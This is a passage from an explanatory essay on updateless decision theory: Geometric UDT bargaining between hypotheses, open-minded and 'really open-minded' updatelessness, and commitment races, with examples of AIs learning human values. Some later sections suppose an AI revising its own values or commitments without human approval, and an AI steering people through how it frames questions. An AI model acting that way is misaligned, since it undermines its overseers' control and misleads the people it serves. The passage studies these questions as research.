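In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, wrote that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless. To learn, it must at some point start acting on something like its updated beliefs, and it then stops trying to do well in the branches that those beliefs exclude. Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic.

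In the repeated mugging, the agent then keeps paying if the predictor uses a coin, because how the coin lands is a physical fact. If the predictor uses a digit of π instead, the agent stops paying once it has worked out the digit.

One argument for treating logic differently is that an agent's early opinions about mathematics are unreliable. Demski and colleagues discuss logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements the agent has not yet proved or refuted, and improving them as it computes. These probabilities can be almost anything at first, so an agent that committed to them would follow nearly arbitrary policies. A prior of one half for a fair coin is easier to justify as a starting point.

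The position requires a line between the two kinds of fact, and Kokotajlo's doubts about a clean distinction between empirical evidence and a priori reasoning apply here too. If the agent reads the digit of π from a calculator, it learns a mathematical fact by observing a physical object. The line also doesn't protect the shopkeeper, since the absence of lizards is a physical fact. Kosoy expects a formal version of the position to imply something like Eventual Learning but has not proved it. That version uses a "no-regret" criterion, which roughly requires the agent to do about as well in the long run as if it had known the relevant facts from the start.

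### A different kind of open-mindedness

Demski subtitled his post a defence of open-minded updatelessness, but as Clifton pointed out in the comments, the proposal goes further than the one that Macé, Clifton and Kollin made in 2023. Under the 2023 proposal, an agent revises its prior only when it becomes aware of new possibilities or when it reflects on the principles by which it sets priors, which could lead it to an objective prior if there is one. Learning that a coin landed heads is neither of these, so an agent that had both outcomes in mind from the start, and saw nothing wrong with giving each a probability of one half, would pay every week for ever.

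The 2023 proposal can still deal with the lizards in the way Dai favoured. The shopkeeper might reflect on how to set priors and conclude that it should never have given the lizards more than one chance in ten thousand. Stocking pears is then worth $100 a week and stocking apples about $500, so it switches to apples without having updated on anything. But it needs a principle that makes the lizards implausible without relying on the fact that it has never seen one. If its best principles still give them one chance in a thousand, it stocks pears for ever, while an agent with the square-root schedule switches to apples in week 9.

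Demski also has reasons for wanting the prior to change that do not depend on the weekly mugging. One is that an AI's makers may be unsure which prior is really theirs. Another is that the hypotheses within a prior might bargain with one another, which could explain why an agent should pay the predictor a limited number of times and then stop.

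## Can rival hypotheses bargain over a single policy?

An agent whose prior lags behind its evidence still uses one set of probabilities at a time. Demski also considers splitting the prior into hypotheses and adopting the policy they would agree on if they could negotiate. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, and only sketches it. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns it into a definite rule. The bargaining is a metaphor. A single agent calculates how good each policy would be under each hypothesis, then looks for a policy that is acceptable under all of them.

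### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's test case is a superintelligent AI that has to find out what humans value. Its makers have narrowed the answer down to puppies or rainbows and think the two equally likely. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. The AI can tell which they value within three seconds of starting up.

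It has four policies, and their expected values depend on whether each hypothesis about human values counts only its own world or both.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, UDT does what the AI's makers hoped. The AI never updates its prior, but the best policy ex ante is to look at the humans and make whatever they value. Learning values is compatible with updatelessness here, for the same reason that an updateless agent can bet on a coin it has seen land heads.

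In the second column, UDT always makes rainbows. If humans value rainbows, the rainbows the AI makes in their own world are worth 100, and those it would have made in the puppy-loving world are worth another 100. Half of 200 is 100, which beats the 95 from making what humans value. So if humans actually value puppies, the AI still makes rainbows, even though it learns this in three seconds.

Diffractor calls a hypothesis that counts what happens in both worlds a *nosy neighbour*. Demski explains that a hypothesis can do this even though only one of the worlds is real, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy-loving world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow-loving one, and a person who values simulated puppies would then care what the AI did there. Even without a simulation, mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds, so anyone who cares about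 what is true of those descriptions has nosy values. The link can also be indirect. A predictor in the puppy-loving world might create or destroy real puppies according to what the AI would have done in the other world, much as the predictor in the counterfactual mugging pays according to what the agent would have done on heads.

The makers could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. Someone who thinks torture is wrong will probably think it wrong even in a world whose inhabitants approve of it. A reader similarly proposed telling the AI to match its own output to the values it observes, instead of asking it to make those values prevail everywhere. This also works only if the makers don't care about the other worlds.

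### The rule

Demski combines UDT with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The gains have to be measured from a disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if there is no agreement. For this Demski uses the outcome of the updateful policy. The agent works out what it would do if it updated on everything it observed, treats that as the default, and then chooses the policy that maximises

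[*U*₁(policy) − *U*₁(default)] × [*U*₂(policy) − *U*₂(default)] × …

where *U*₁ is the expected utility of a policy if the first hypothesis is true, *U*₂ is its expected utility if the second is true, and so on.

A reader pointed out that the formula, taken literally, can recommend a policy that is worse than the default under both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the first column of the table, the default is to make what humans value, which is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Making what they do not value is worth nothing either way, so the "gains" are −100 and −90 and their product is 9,000. The default has a product of zero, so the formula recommends the worst of the four policies. The remedy, which is standard in bargaining theory, is to consider only policies that are at least as good as the default under every hypothesis.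 The AI then makes what humans value.

With nosy hypotheses it does the same. Suppose the AI in the puppy-loving world switches a tenth of its resources from puppies to rainbows. The switch gains 10 if humans value rainbows and loses 9 if they value puppies. Every change that benefits one hypothesis harms the other, so there is nothing to trade and the AI stays at the default. The opposite policy, making whatever humans do not value, also gives 100 and 90, so the AI needs a tie-breaking rule that favours the default. Ordinary UDT would have made rainbows in every world, leaving the puppy hypothesis with nothing.

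A bargain does help when the AI can make more in each world of what humans value in the other. Change Demski's numbers so that the AI can make either 100 worth of rainbows or 180 worth of puppies in the rainbow-loving world, and either 90 worth of puppies or 200 worth of rainbows in the puppy-loving one. The default is still worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. If the AI instead makes puppies in the rainbow-loving world and rainbows in the puppy-loving one, the policy is worth 200 if humans value rainbows and 180 if they value puppies. The gains over the default are 100 and 90, and no other policy, including mixtures, gives a product of gains above 9,000.

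Disconcertingly, under the swap, humans who love puppies would watch a superintelligence learn this about them and then fill their universe with rainbows, because it would have made puppies had they loved rainbows. Like paying on heads, this makes sense only if outcomes in the other branch count. Suppose the makers also consider a version of the puppy hypothesis on which only puppies in the actual world count, and the AI cannot tell the two versions apart by observation. The swap would reduce the value under this second version from 90 to 0, so the rule forbids it.

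At even odds, ordinary UDT also makes the swap, which has an expected value of 190 under the prior, compared with 150 for always making rainbows. The two theories can differ when the odds are uneven. If the makers think it 70 per cent likely that humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 210 and the swap 194, so UDT makes only rainbows, while Geometric UDT still makes the swap.

Demski suggests optionally raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. At 70 per cent, the AI would then use 5 per cent of its resources in the rainbow-loving world for rainbows, and the puppy hypothesis would get 171 instead of 180. Changing the units of the gains multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and doesn't change their order, so this refinement doesn't favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are smaller than 1, as one reader worried it would.

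### Five muggings

The hope in the 2024 essay was that bargaining would explain why an agent should pay the predictor a few times and then stop. An ordinary UDT agent never stops paying, but a bargain might depend on how much one side has already given up.

In Demski's example, an agent with $500 faces five counterfactual muggings that all depend on one coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent pays $100 each time it agrees. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000 for each time it would have agreed. The two sides of the coin are the bargaining parties, each with a disagreement point of $0, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

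| Payments | Wealth on tails | Wealth on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This is the limited payment Demski was looking for, but it depends on the assumption that disagreement leaves both sides with nothing. On heads, the agent accepts a $200 loss because it would supposedly lose all $500 otherwise, but nobody would take the $500 if it refused to pay.

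The later rule uses the updateful outcome as the disagreement point. An updateful agent always refuses to pay, so it keeps its $500 on both heads and tails. Compared with that outcome, making *n* payments gains $10,000*n* on tails and loses $100*n* on heads. Every policy that includes a payment therefore leaves the heads side worse off than the default, so the agent never pays. Demski does not do this calculation in either post, but notes in the first that a single mugging gives the two sides nothing to bargain about, because the branch that receives the money has nothing to offer the branch that pays.

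Philosophers have met the same difficulty in a neighbouring subject. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and chooses the act that her theories would agree on under the Nash solution. They point out that there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so one simply has to select a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. Among their candidates are the worst available outcome for each party and the outcome of letting a randomly chosen party decide everything. Applied to the five muggings, these give yet more answers:

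| Disagreement point | Heads | Tails | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either side | $0 | $0 | 2 |
| Worst available outcome for each side | $0 | $500 | 2 or 3 (a tie) |
| A random side decides everything | $250 | $25,500 | 2 or 3, at random |
| What an updateful agent would get | $500 | $500 | 0 |

### Who are the parties?

The answer also depends on how the agent splits its prior. Suppose it treats "the predictor tossed a fair coin" as a single hypothesis that covers both outcomes. Then the bargain has only one party, whose expected gain is $4,950 per payment, so the agent pays all five times. If the predictor comes back every week for ever, the agent pays every time. So with the updateful disagreement point, the agent pays always or never, depending on the split.

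Splitting the prior very finely makes the agent effectively updateful. Suppose it faces ten muggings with ten independent coins and treats every possible sequence of results as a separate hypothesis. If all ten coins land heads, an agent that planned to pay loses $1,000 and receives nothing. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand, but a loss under any hypothesis rules out a policy, so the agent rejects a plan with an expected value of $49,500 before the tosses. An agent that doesn't split its prior at all is an ordinary UDT agent.

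The rule does solve the problem of the shopkeeper who stocks pears to please imaginary lizards, if Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses. An updateful shopkeeper on Earth stocks apples, and switching to pears would cost $500 a week if the Earth hypothesis is true. The lizards' $1 million would be a gain only in Lizard World, and Earth would gain nothing in return, so the shopkeeper stocks apples and would do so even if the reward were $1 billion. Demski asked in 2024 whether bargaining could justify ignoring such "greedy" branches, and in this case it does.

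But tails stands to heads as Lizard World stands to Earth, since in each case one branch gives up a little so that the other can gain a lot. To ignore the lizards and still pay the predictor, the agent has to put the lizards in a separate hypothesis and keep both sides of the coin together in another. Demski may well intend this, since the post presents the hypotheses as rival views about human values or about which prior is correct, and uncertainty about a fair coin is neither. Still, the bargaining rule does not supply this distinction, so the agent must decide beforehand which uncertainties to split into separate hypotheses, and that is close to deciding which facts it should learn from.

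The outcome of Alice's game of Chicken also depends on how the hypotheses are split. If "the predictor is normal" and "the predictor is crazy" are separate hypotheses, resolving to dare gives her 1 more than swerving under the first and 9 less under the second. So she swerves no matter how improbable the crazy predictor is, and normal predictors take advantage of her.

Suppose instead that one of her hypotheses is that 2 per cent of predictors are crazy and the other is that 30 per cent are. Always daring is still ruled out, because on the second hypothesis it is worth −3, while swerving is worth −1. But if the predictor can foresee only the probability that she dares, she can randomise as before, daring back just over one time in ten. This policy is worth about −0.04 on the first hypothesis and −0.57 on the second. Both are better than the −1 she gets from swerving, so she adopts it. In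 this case the bargain recovers most of what an early commitment would have gained, and she doesn't have to settle which hypothesis is right.

### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

One reader thought that UDT already had the right answer. On this view, if both hypotheses are nosy, there is no point in finding out which world the AI is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

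Demski replied that this depends on what the 50 per cent represents. If humans care half about rainbows and half about puppies, the reader is right. If instead they have definite values but do not know what these are, the best outcome is to maximise the true ones, and Geometric UDT comes close to that. The reader asked whether assuming nosiness undoes this distinction. Demski partly conceded, agreeing that the expected-utility case for having the AI respond to human values relies on those values not being nosy, but still argued that humans would know Geometric UDT to be better by their true values, "whatever they are".

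That claim is correct when Geometric UDT is compared with an updateful AI, because the rule gives every hypothesis at least what it would get from one, but it is not correct when the comparison is with UDT. In the nosy example, always making rainbows gives people who love rainbows 200, while Geometric UDT gives them 100. Geometric UDT guarantees at least 90 instead of a gamble between 200 and nothing, but its expected value is 5 lower. Demski regards the bad side of the gamble as an avoidable catastrophe. An advocate of expected utility can answer that if it were so terrible, the utilities should already have reflected that.

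A better argument for the bargain is that UDT's preference for rainbows depends entirely on 100 being more than 90. The 100 measures what rainbows are worth to people who value rainbows, the 90 measures what puppies are worth to people who value puppies, and it isn't clear what would put the two on a common scale. If a universe of puppies scored 110 instead, UDT would always make puppies. The Nash product doesn't need a common scale, because multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest product. Critics of maximising expected value across moral theories object that it requires comparing value between theories and that it can let a theory with extreme stakes determine every choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss both objections but tentatively conclude that at least one version of that approach is better than bargaining overall.

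### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

The bargain in the swap example fails if it includes two more hypotheses, one on which paperclips are good and one on which they are equally bad. Any policy that changes the number of paperclips makes one of them worse off. Any policy that leaves the number unchanged gives both a gain of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The swap now scores 100 × 90 × 0 × 0, the same as the default, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. A reader asked whether one conflicting pair prevents a bargain, and Demski agreed that it does. Weighting by probability doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even a pair to which the agent gives one chance in a billion would have the same effect.

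A simple repair is to multiply only the gains of hypotheses that some permissible policy could benefit. The paperclip pair would then drop out and the swap would go ahead. But the repair fails if every hypothesis has an opposite, including ones on which puppies or rainbows are bad. Then any policy that benefits one hypothesis harms another, and the agent is stuck with the updateful policy. Demski expects this to be common in machine learning, where a broad class of possible values will tend to include the reverse of each. A suggested solution is for the agent to bargain only within a "winning coalition", a subset of hypotheses chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values. Demski has not worked out how to choose the coalition. Choosing it requires excluding some hypotheses in advance, which Demski was unwilling to do to the nosy ones.

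### A fair prior and an honest one

If some policy would benefit every hypothesis at once, the bargain ends at a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better on one hypothesis without being worse on another. No policy can benefit both hypotheses in the paperclip pair, and the agent may stay at a default that is not Pareto-optimal. Demski cites the complete class theorems from statistics, which imply that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some prior. A Geometric UDT agent that reaches a Pareto-optimal policy is therefore still a UDT agent, but it acts on what Demski calls a fair prior instead of its honest one.

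The honest prior and the fair prior can be close. In the nosy example with Demski's original numbers, the default is Pareto-optimal and there is nothing to trade. The honest prior for rainbows is 1/2, and the fair prior, at which all four policies have the same expected value, is 9/19, or about 0.47. The difference is much larger in the five muggings with a disagreement point of $0. There, paying twice is optimal only for an agent that gives heads a probability of 100/101, about 99 per cent, even though everyone agrees that the coin is fair.

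In geometric UDT, the weight a fair prior gives each hypothesis depends on what each hypothesis stands to gain, not on how likely it is. The revised prior of Macé and colleagues is instead the probability the agent should have given a hypothesis at time 0. When a reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on the agent's values, Demski replied that in UDT probabilities feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about each branch.

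The fair prior can therefore depend on which decisions the agent considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two moral theories that disagree on both questions and differ on which matters more. If the bargaining covers each question separately, she should toss a coin for each. If it covers both at once, she follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory, so she lets the two die and spends the money on reducing extinction risk.

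The same thing happens with muggings. Suppose a second predictor uses the first one's coin with the sides reversed, asking for $100 on tails and paying $10,000 on heads. An agent that treats the two sides as separate hypotheses and considers each predictor alone refuses both. If it considers them together, it agrees to pay both and ends up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. Geometric UDT chooses whole policies, so in principle it always considers all the deals together. But an agent with limited computing power has to decide many things one at a time, and it may never notice that two deals it refused would have been profitable together.

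## Should an AI be able to revise its standards of reasoning too?

The revised prior of Macé and colleagues and Demski's fair prior both change the weights an agent gives to its hypotheses. An agent that commits early may also be reasoning badly, and then its commitment can be foolish even if it has thought of every hypothesis.

Suppose Alice has known about the crazy predictor from the start. She used the principle of indifference to give the crazy type a prior of one half, and planned to swerve. Later she decides that indifference is a poor guide and that she should have asked how often a preference for crashing would survive. That gives her a prior of 0.02, at which she should have planned to dare. She has made no observation and thought of no new possibility.

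Macé and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent's standards of reasoning could change, but do not model it. They write that an agent's principles for setting priors "may themselves change as the agent reflects", and that it should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments when it finds better principles. They also ask, without answering, whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. A change in values, like a change of prior, can reverse a decision. For example, with a prior of 0.02, Alice should plan to swerve after all if she decides that a crash is ten times as bad as she had thought.

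DiGiovanni, crediting Clifton with the suggestion, extends the idea to *really open-minded updatelessness* (ROMU), in which an agent may make any revision that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse. Besides its hypotheses and its principles for setting priors, the agent can revise its decision theory, its view of what kinds of things exist, and whether to use priors at all. It remains updateless because it still asks what it should have committed to at time 0. After seeing the coin land heads, it pays the predictor unless a wiser version of itself would have decided before the toss to refuse.

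### Locked into priors

DiGiovanni's example shows how such a commitment can go wrong. An AI commits to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted. It defines that version as having its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and view of what exists, all of which can change. Later the AI gives up Bayesian epistemology, on which rational beliefs are probabilities that one revises by conditioning, and stops thinking in terms of priors. But its commitment still refers to a version of itself that has a prior, so it has to go on acting like a Bayesian.

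For example, suppose the AI is in Alice's place and must either dare or swerve outright. On reflection, it thinks that nothing justifies a single probability for the crazy type, only a range from 0.02 to 0.3. It also thinks that when the probability is this uncertain, one should choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Daring is worth between −0.2 and −3 and swerving is worth −1, so it now believes it should have planned to swerve. But the commitment requires a single probability. If the last principle it held as a Bayesian gives 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and the AI has to dare.

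The AI could avoid this by leaving "maximally wise" undefined and letting its later self interpret the phrase. But on seeing heads, its later self could decide that a wise agent updates on what it sees and keeps its $100. A predictor who foresaw this would pay nothing on tails. Only an agent whose definition rules out that conclusion can get the $450 that paying is worth ex ante. The definition therefore has to keep the agent paying while still allowing it to change its mind about what wisdom is.

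DiGiovanni eases this problem a little by noting that an agent can decide in an updateless way without accepting UDT's view of what makes a decision good. An agent that decides this way for the practical advantages could change its mind about UDT and still have reason to keep paying.

### Which prior is the right one?

Demski reaches a similar conclusion by considering the choice an AI's designers face. Suppose they know exactly what humans value and how to build a working UDT agent, and only have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds that humans don't believe in. If it already includes too many facts, the AI will turn down bets that humans would have wanted it to take. The obvious choice is humans' own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is.

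Suppose the designers have narrowed the choice of prior down to two candidates, P1 and P2. (These are rivals, unlike the successive priors *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on that one agent gets by updating.) Humans can't tell which candidate is theirs, but a superintelligent AI could. Suppose also that P2 is so bad that an AI giving the two equal weight would do something catastrophic by the standards of P1. The designers would then want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and drop the other, which means updating.

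Demski adds that the designers, like their AI, are still working out which prior to use, so they have no good reason to bind themselves to their current beliefs. He thinks people are less uncertain about what they believe than about which beliefs they endorse.

The critic in Demski's post objects that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because if it rates possible sets of beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions, it will rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. For example, Alice can think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are. If she trusts him completely, her probability for a claim, given that his is *y*, is also *y*.

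She can trust a wiser version of herself in the same way. Suppose she thinks her wiser self is equally likely to give the crazy predictor a prior of 0.02 or 0.18. Her own prior is then 0.1, at which daring and swerving are both worth −1. If she could learn her wiser self's prior before committing, she would dare if it were 0.02, for an expected value of −0.2, and swerve if it were 0.18, for −1. That averages −0.6, so by her current estimate, learning her wiser self's prior is worth 0.4 to her.

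The critic points out that this is just ordinary updating on what the wiser self would say. Demski answers that a limited agent may be unable to do it. To plan for every answer a larger mind might give, the agent's prior would have to contain a model of that mind. An agent that can't hold such a model has to be able to replace its prior outright.

### The two envelopes

A reader doubted that the example of P1 and P2 requires updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening another costs $10,000. A long computation would reveal which is which. Opening one at random is worth −$4,950, opening neither is worth $0, and doing the computation first is worth $100. A UDT agent therefore does the computation if it has time, and otherwise opens neither. The best policy ex ante already includes doing the computation, so the agent should be able to find out which prior is correct in the same way.

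Demski answered that this works only if neither candidate depends on what the AI does when the other is correct. Hypotheses that break this condition are the nosy neighbours that made an AI fill a puppy-loving world with rainbows. The reader found these hypotheses hard to picture in the envelope example, where the left envelope would have to contain $100 even in the world where the right one does. They are easier to picture in a prior, where Lizard World is an example.

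The shopkeeper's choice between apples and pears can illustrate both sides. Suppose P1 gives Lizard World no chance and P2 gives it one in a thousand. The designers think the two priors equally likely to be the human one, and the AI running the shop will find out which is. Apples earn $500 a week more than pears, and the lizards pay $2 million a week. What the AI does depends on which conduct they reward:

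| Policy | Lizards reward stocking pears after finding P2 | Lizards reward stocking pears whatever the AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Always apples | $499.75 | $499.75 |
| Always pears | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apples if P1, pears if P2 | $1,250 | $250 |

The reader is right about the middle column, where UDT recommends acting on the discovery, as it does with the envelopes. In the last column, UDT recommends pears in every case, so the AI keeps stocking them even after it has established that the human prior is P1, under which there are no lizards.

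An AI that discarded P2 after finding that P1 was correct would stock apples. It would still pay in the counterfactual mugging, because under P1 a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads. So an agent can update on which prior is correct while remaining updateless about everything within that prior, which is roughly the compromise Demski wants.

But this depends on treating the lizards as part of a dispute about priors. If the designers had simply given Lizard World a probability of 1 in 2,000 as an ordinary fact about the world, there would be no P2 to discard. Demski also grants that the lizards in the last column may make no sense, but he argues that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without letting the agent learn. Someone who thought such hypotheses always make sense could reply that the pears are one more counterfactual mugging and that the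 AI is right to pay.

### Reflection, manipulation and drift

An AI that defers to a wiser version of itself also has to recognise when it is getting wiser. DiGiovanni lists as an unsolved problem how to tell which changes in one's philosophical standards are progress, which are manipulation, and which are arbitrary drift. Ideal reflection might mean reflection with full information, but no real agent has that, so someone would have to specify which kinds of information matter most.

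In bargaining, the other side has a motive to influence Alice's reasoning. A predictor that wants her to swerve could try to persuade her that the crazy type deserves a prior above 1/10. It may find it easier to persuade her to adopt the cautious rule, which has her decide based on the worst case within a range of reasonable priors. Then it would only need to show that a prior above 1/10 is reasonable. The argument for caution might even be good, which would make it hard for Alice to dismiss.

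Alice's standards can drift even without an adversary. If she begins with a prior of 0.02 and revises her principles ten times, each time raising the odds of the crazy type by a fifth, she ends at about 0.11 and swerves. She endorses each revision by the standards she held after the previous one. She could catch the drift by checking each change against her original standards, but that would also block any real improvement her original self could not appreciate.

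Asking people for help is an obvious safeguard, but it may fail when an AI needs to judge whether it is manipulating them, as Joe Carlsmith explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, points out that a very capable AI will often be able to predict how people would respond to whatever it says. It may have to decide whether an action is manipulative when the situation is too complicated to explain or there is no time to ask. Worse, it may know that people would give opposite answers depending on how it framed the question, so its choice of framing would determine the answer.

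Carlsmith concludes that such an AI must extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. He suspects there is often no objectively correct way to do this, but that people may still care that it is done their way. A superintelligence would know how humans reason about such things, so the harder task is to make it reason like that itself.

This is a difficulty for ROMU because an AI's maximally wise self may have started from standards its developers reject. For example, an AI that starts from causal decision theory may see no reason to pay a predictor that has already made its prediction, while one that starts from evidential decision theory may endorse paying. Each could reflect flawlessly by its own standards and still think the other mistaken. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, says in a 2026 research agenda that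 attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so early AIs and their makers might shape the attitudes of later AIs. Other researchers expect more convergence, at least among agents whose starting points are not too far apart.

### What developers would have to settle

DiGiovanni argues for settling some of this in advance with an imagined dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI. The AI has mastered every field in which results can show who is right. One copy assigns a probability of 0.213 to the claim that certain distant superintelligences make decisions much as it does. Asked why it trusts the methods behind that number, it says they have produced accurate forecasts and good outcomes. The other copy replies that this doesn't show why the same methods should apply to a question that no outcome will settle. They agree to idealise their developers' views instead, but then realise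 they don't know what "idealise" means.

The first AIs that people hand such questions to therefore need suitable attitudes already, because those attitudes will shape their successors'. Developers can't infer these attitudes from good behaviour, since an AI that obeys instructions and excels at checkable tasks may still approach uncheckable questions in ways its developers would reject. In 2012, Yudkowsky argued against having an AI answer a philosophical question that its makers could not solve. He thought the makers lacked a procedure that would produce the right answer, and that more computing power would not supply one.

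Carlsmith thinks this asks too much of developers. They don't need to answer the deep questions now, or know how those questions will eventually be answered. They can first build AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, and then use those AIs to work on the subtler matters. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is also optimistic. Philosophy needs no experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly, and an AI could presumably imitate whatever enables humans to know anything about philosophy.

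Carlsmith's order of work is sensible for questions that can wait, but in a commitment race the questions may be urgent. He names decision theory as an area where a wrong approach could be catastrophic in conflicts and negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts resolving to follow UDT as itself a commitment. An AI that makes that commitment early has already relied on its answers to questions that Carlsmith would leave for later.

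Forbidding early changes can backfire too. The Center's agenda describes a case in which developers prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change. The prohibition would stop the surviving AI from making threats less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about something otherwise unimportant so that an enemy threatens that instead of what really matters. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. But the rules, like an agent's prior, cover only what the developers have thought of, so the developers can write this exception only if they have already heard of surrogate goals.

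Waiting until everyone has reflected can also mean losing an agreement that would have benefited everyone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two great powers that are equally likely to become dominant. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share would give each 5,000. Once both know who will win, the winner no longer has a reason to share. The counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since an agent who will lose the toss has a reason to accept the bet only before learning the result.

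Forethought suggests giving such agreements expiry dates or conditions under which they become void. An AI could do the same with its commitments, and a counterpart could take the terms into account from the beginning. This would work well in the weekly mugging, where the AI could promise to pay for 100 weeks and collect the corresponding prizes on tails. It would work less well in Chicken, because a predictor might wait for the commitment to lapse.

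A different proposal by Forethought comes closer to what ROMU needs. Suppose one person would value resources much more if there are objective moral truths, while another would value them equally either way. They could agree that the second will pay the first if there turn out to be such truths, and that the first will pay the second if there are none. They would choose an AI model as arbiter and settle the wording of the question, the date, and tests of the model's fairness in advance. The deal would be void if the model reached no conclusion. Similarly, an AI could commit to a procedure for revising its standards instead of a definition of wisdom. For example, it could accept a revision only if an arbiter that had not seen its opponent's moves endorsed it. This would avoid locking the AI into a vocabulary of priors and make it harder for an opponent to supply arguments in the middle of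 a game. But the arbiter has its own standards, and as Forethought notes, the parties would have to negotiate over which model to use.

DiGiovanni asks what minimum specification would be good enough to lock in, given the drawbacks of refining it further, and how anyone would know. Neither question has an answer yet. An agent under competitive pressure may commit before it has worked out any specification, and any specification it does choose may fail for reasons it has not thought of. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans the more modest step of testing whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It is wary of simply training models to hold back, because that might also delay the commitments that would prevent a conflict.

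## Is there a way around the trade-off between commitment and learning?

Each proposal so far lets some kinds of information change an agent's policy but not others. Macé and colleagues let in new hypotheses, Demski's Eventual Learning lets in every observation after a delay, and ROMU lets in whatever a wiser self would endorse. In February 2024, Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on being updateless about mathematics, argued that no general rule can tell an agent which information is safe to let in. He was responding to people who expected superintelligent AIs to avoid conflict just by being updateless.

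### What information costs

Soto considers a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. With the sums used earlier, a policy of paying is worth $450 to an agent that doesn't know the digit. If the agent works out the digit and acts on what it finds, it never pays, and the predictor gives it nothing. It therefore has a reason not to find out. But the digit might be useful elsewhere, and Soto imagines a quiz host who asks whether it is odd or even. Suppose the right answer wins $200, so a guess is worth $100.

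An agent that foresees both the quiz and the mugging can get both gains by planning to pay the predictor and to calculate the digit only if the quiz host asks. This plan is worth $650, compared with $550 for never calculating the digit and $200 for calculating it first and acting on it everywhere. Soto argues that agents seldom know in advance which occasions will arise, or how a fact will help or hurt them. An agent that has thought of neither the quiz nor the mugging has to decide in general terms whether to let the digit affect its actions, and it loses something either way.

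Hardly anyone will ever face a counterfactual mugging, but Soto thinks dealings between agents often have the same structure. Alice's policy of doing the opposite of what the predictor does is an example. It is the best response to either of the predictor's moves, but it lets the predictor decide what she does.

As in Kokotajlo's account of commitment races, merely thinking about the opponent can have the same effect. Soto describes a case in which updatelessness drives the race. A player with only vague opinions about her opponent realises that further thought might turn up something she would regret knowing, so she immediately commits to being aggressive, which is the best choice by those opinions. With the payoffs in Chicken, daring beats giving way if the chance that the other driver has already committed is below 10 per cent. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5 per cent will both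 commit, each expecting to lose 0.5, and both will lose 10.

### Learning everything and then choosing what to use

Soto argues that Alice can't avoid the problem by learning all she can and then deciding which facts to act on. She doesn't have to use every fact she knows, but the same problem arises when she decides which ones to use. Suppose she sees the predictor dare and asks herself whether to take the dare into account. If her answer depends on what she has seen, she will take the dare into account, because ignoring it means losing 10. The predictor foresees this and dares. If her answer doesn't depend on what she has seen, she is ignoring the dare because of her prior, as an updateless agent would. Adopting a rule for when to make this decision doesn't help, because that rule also either depends on the dare or doesn't.

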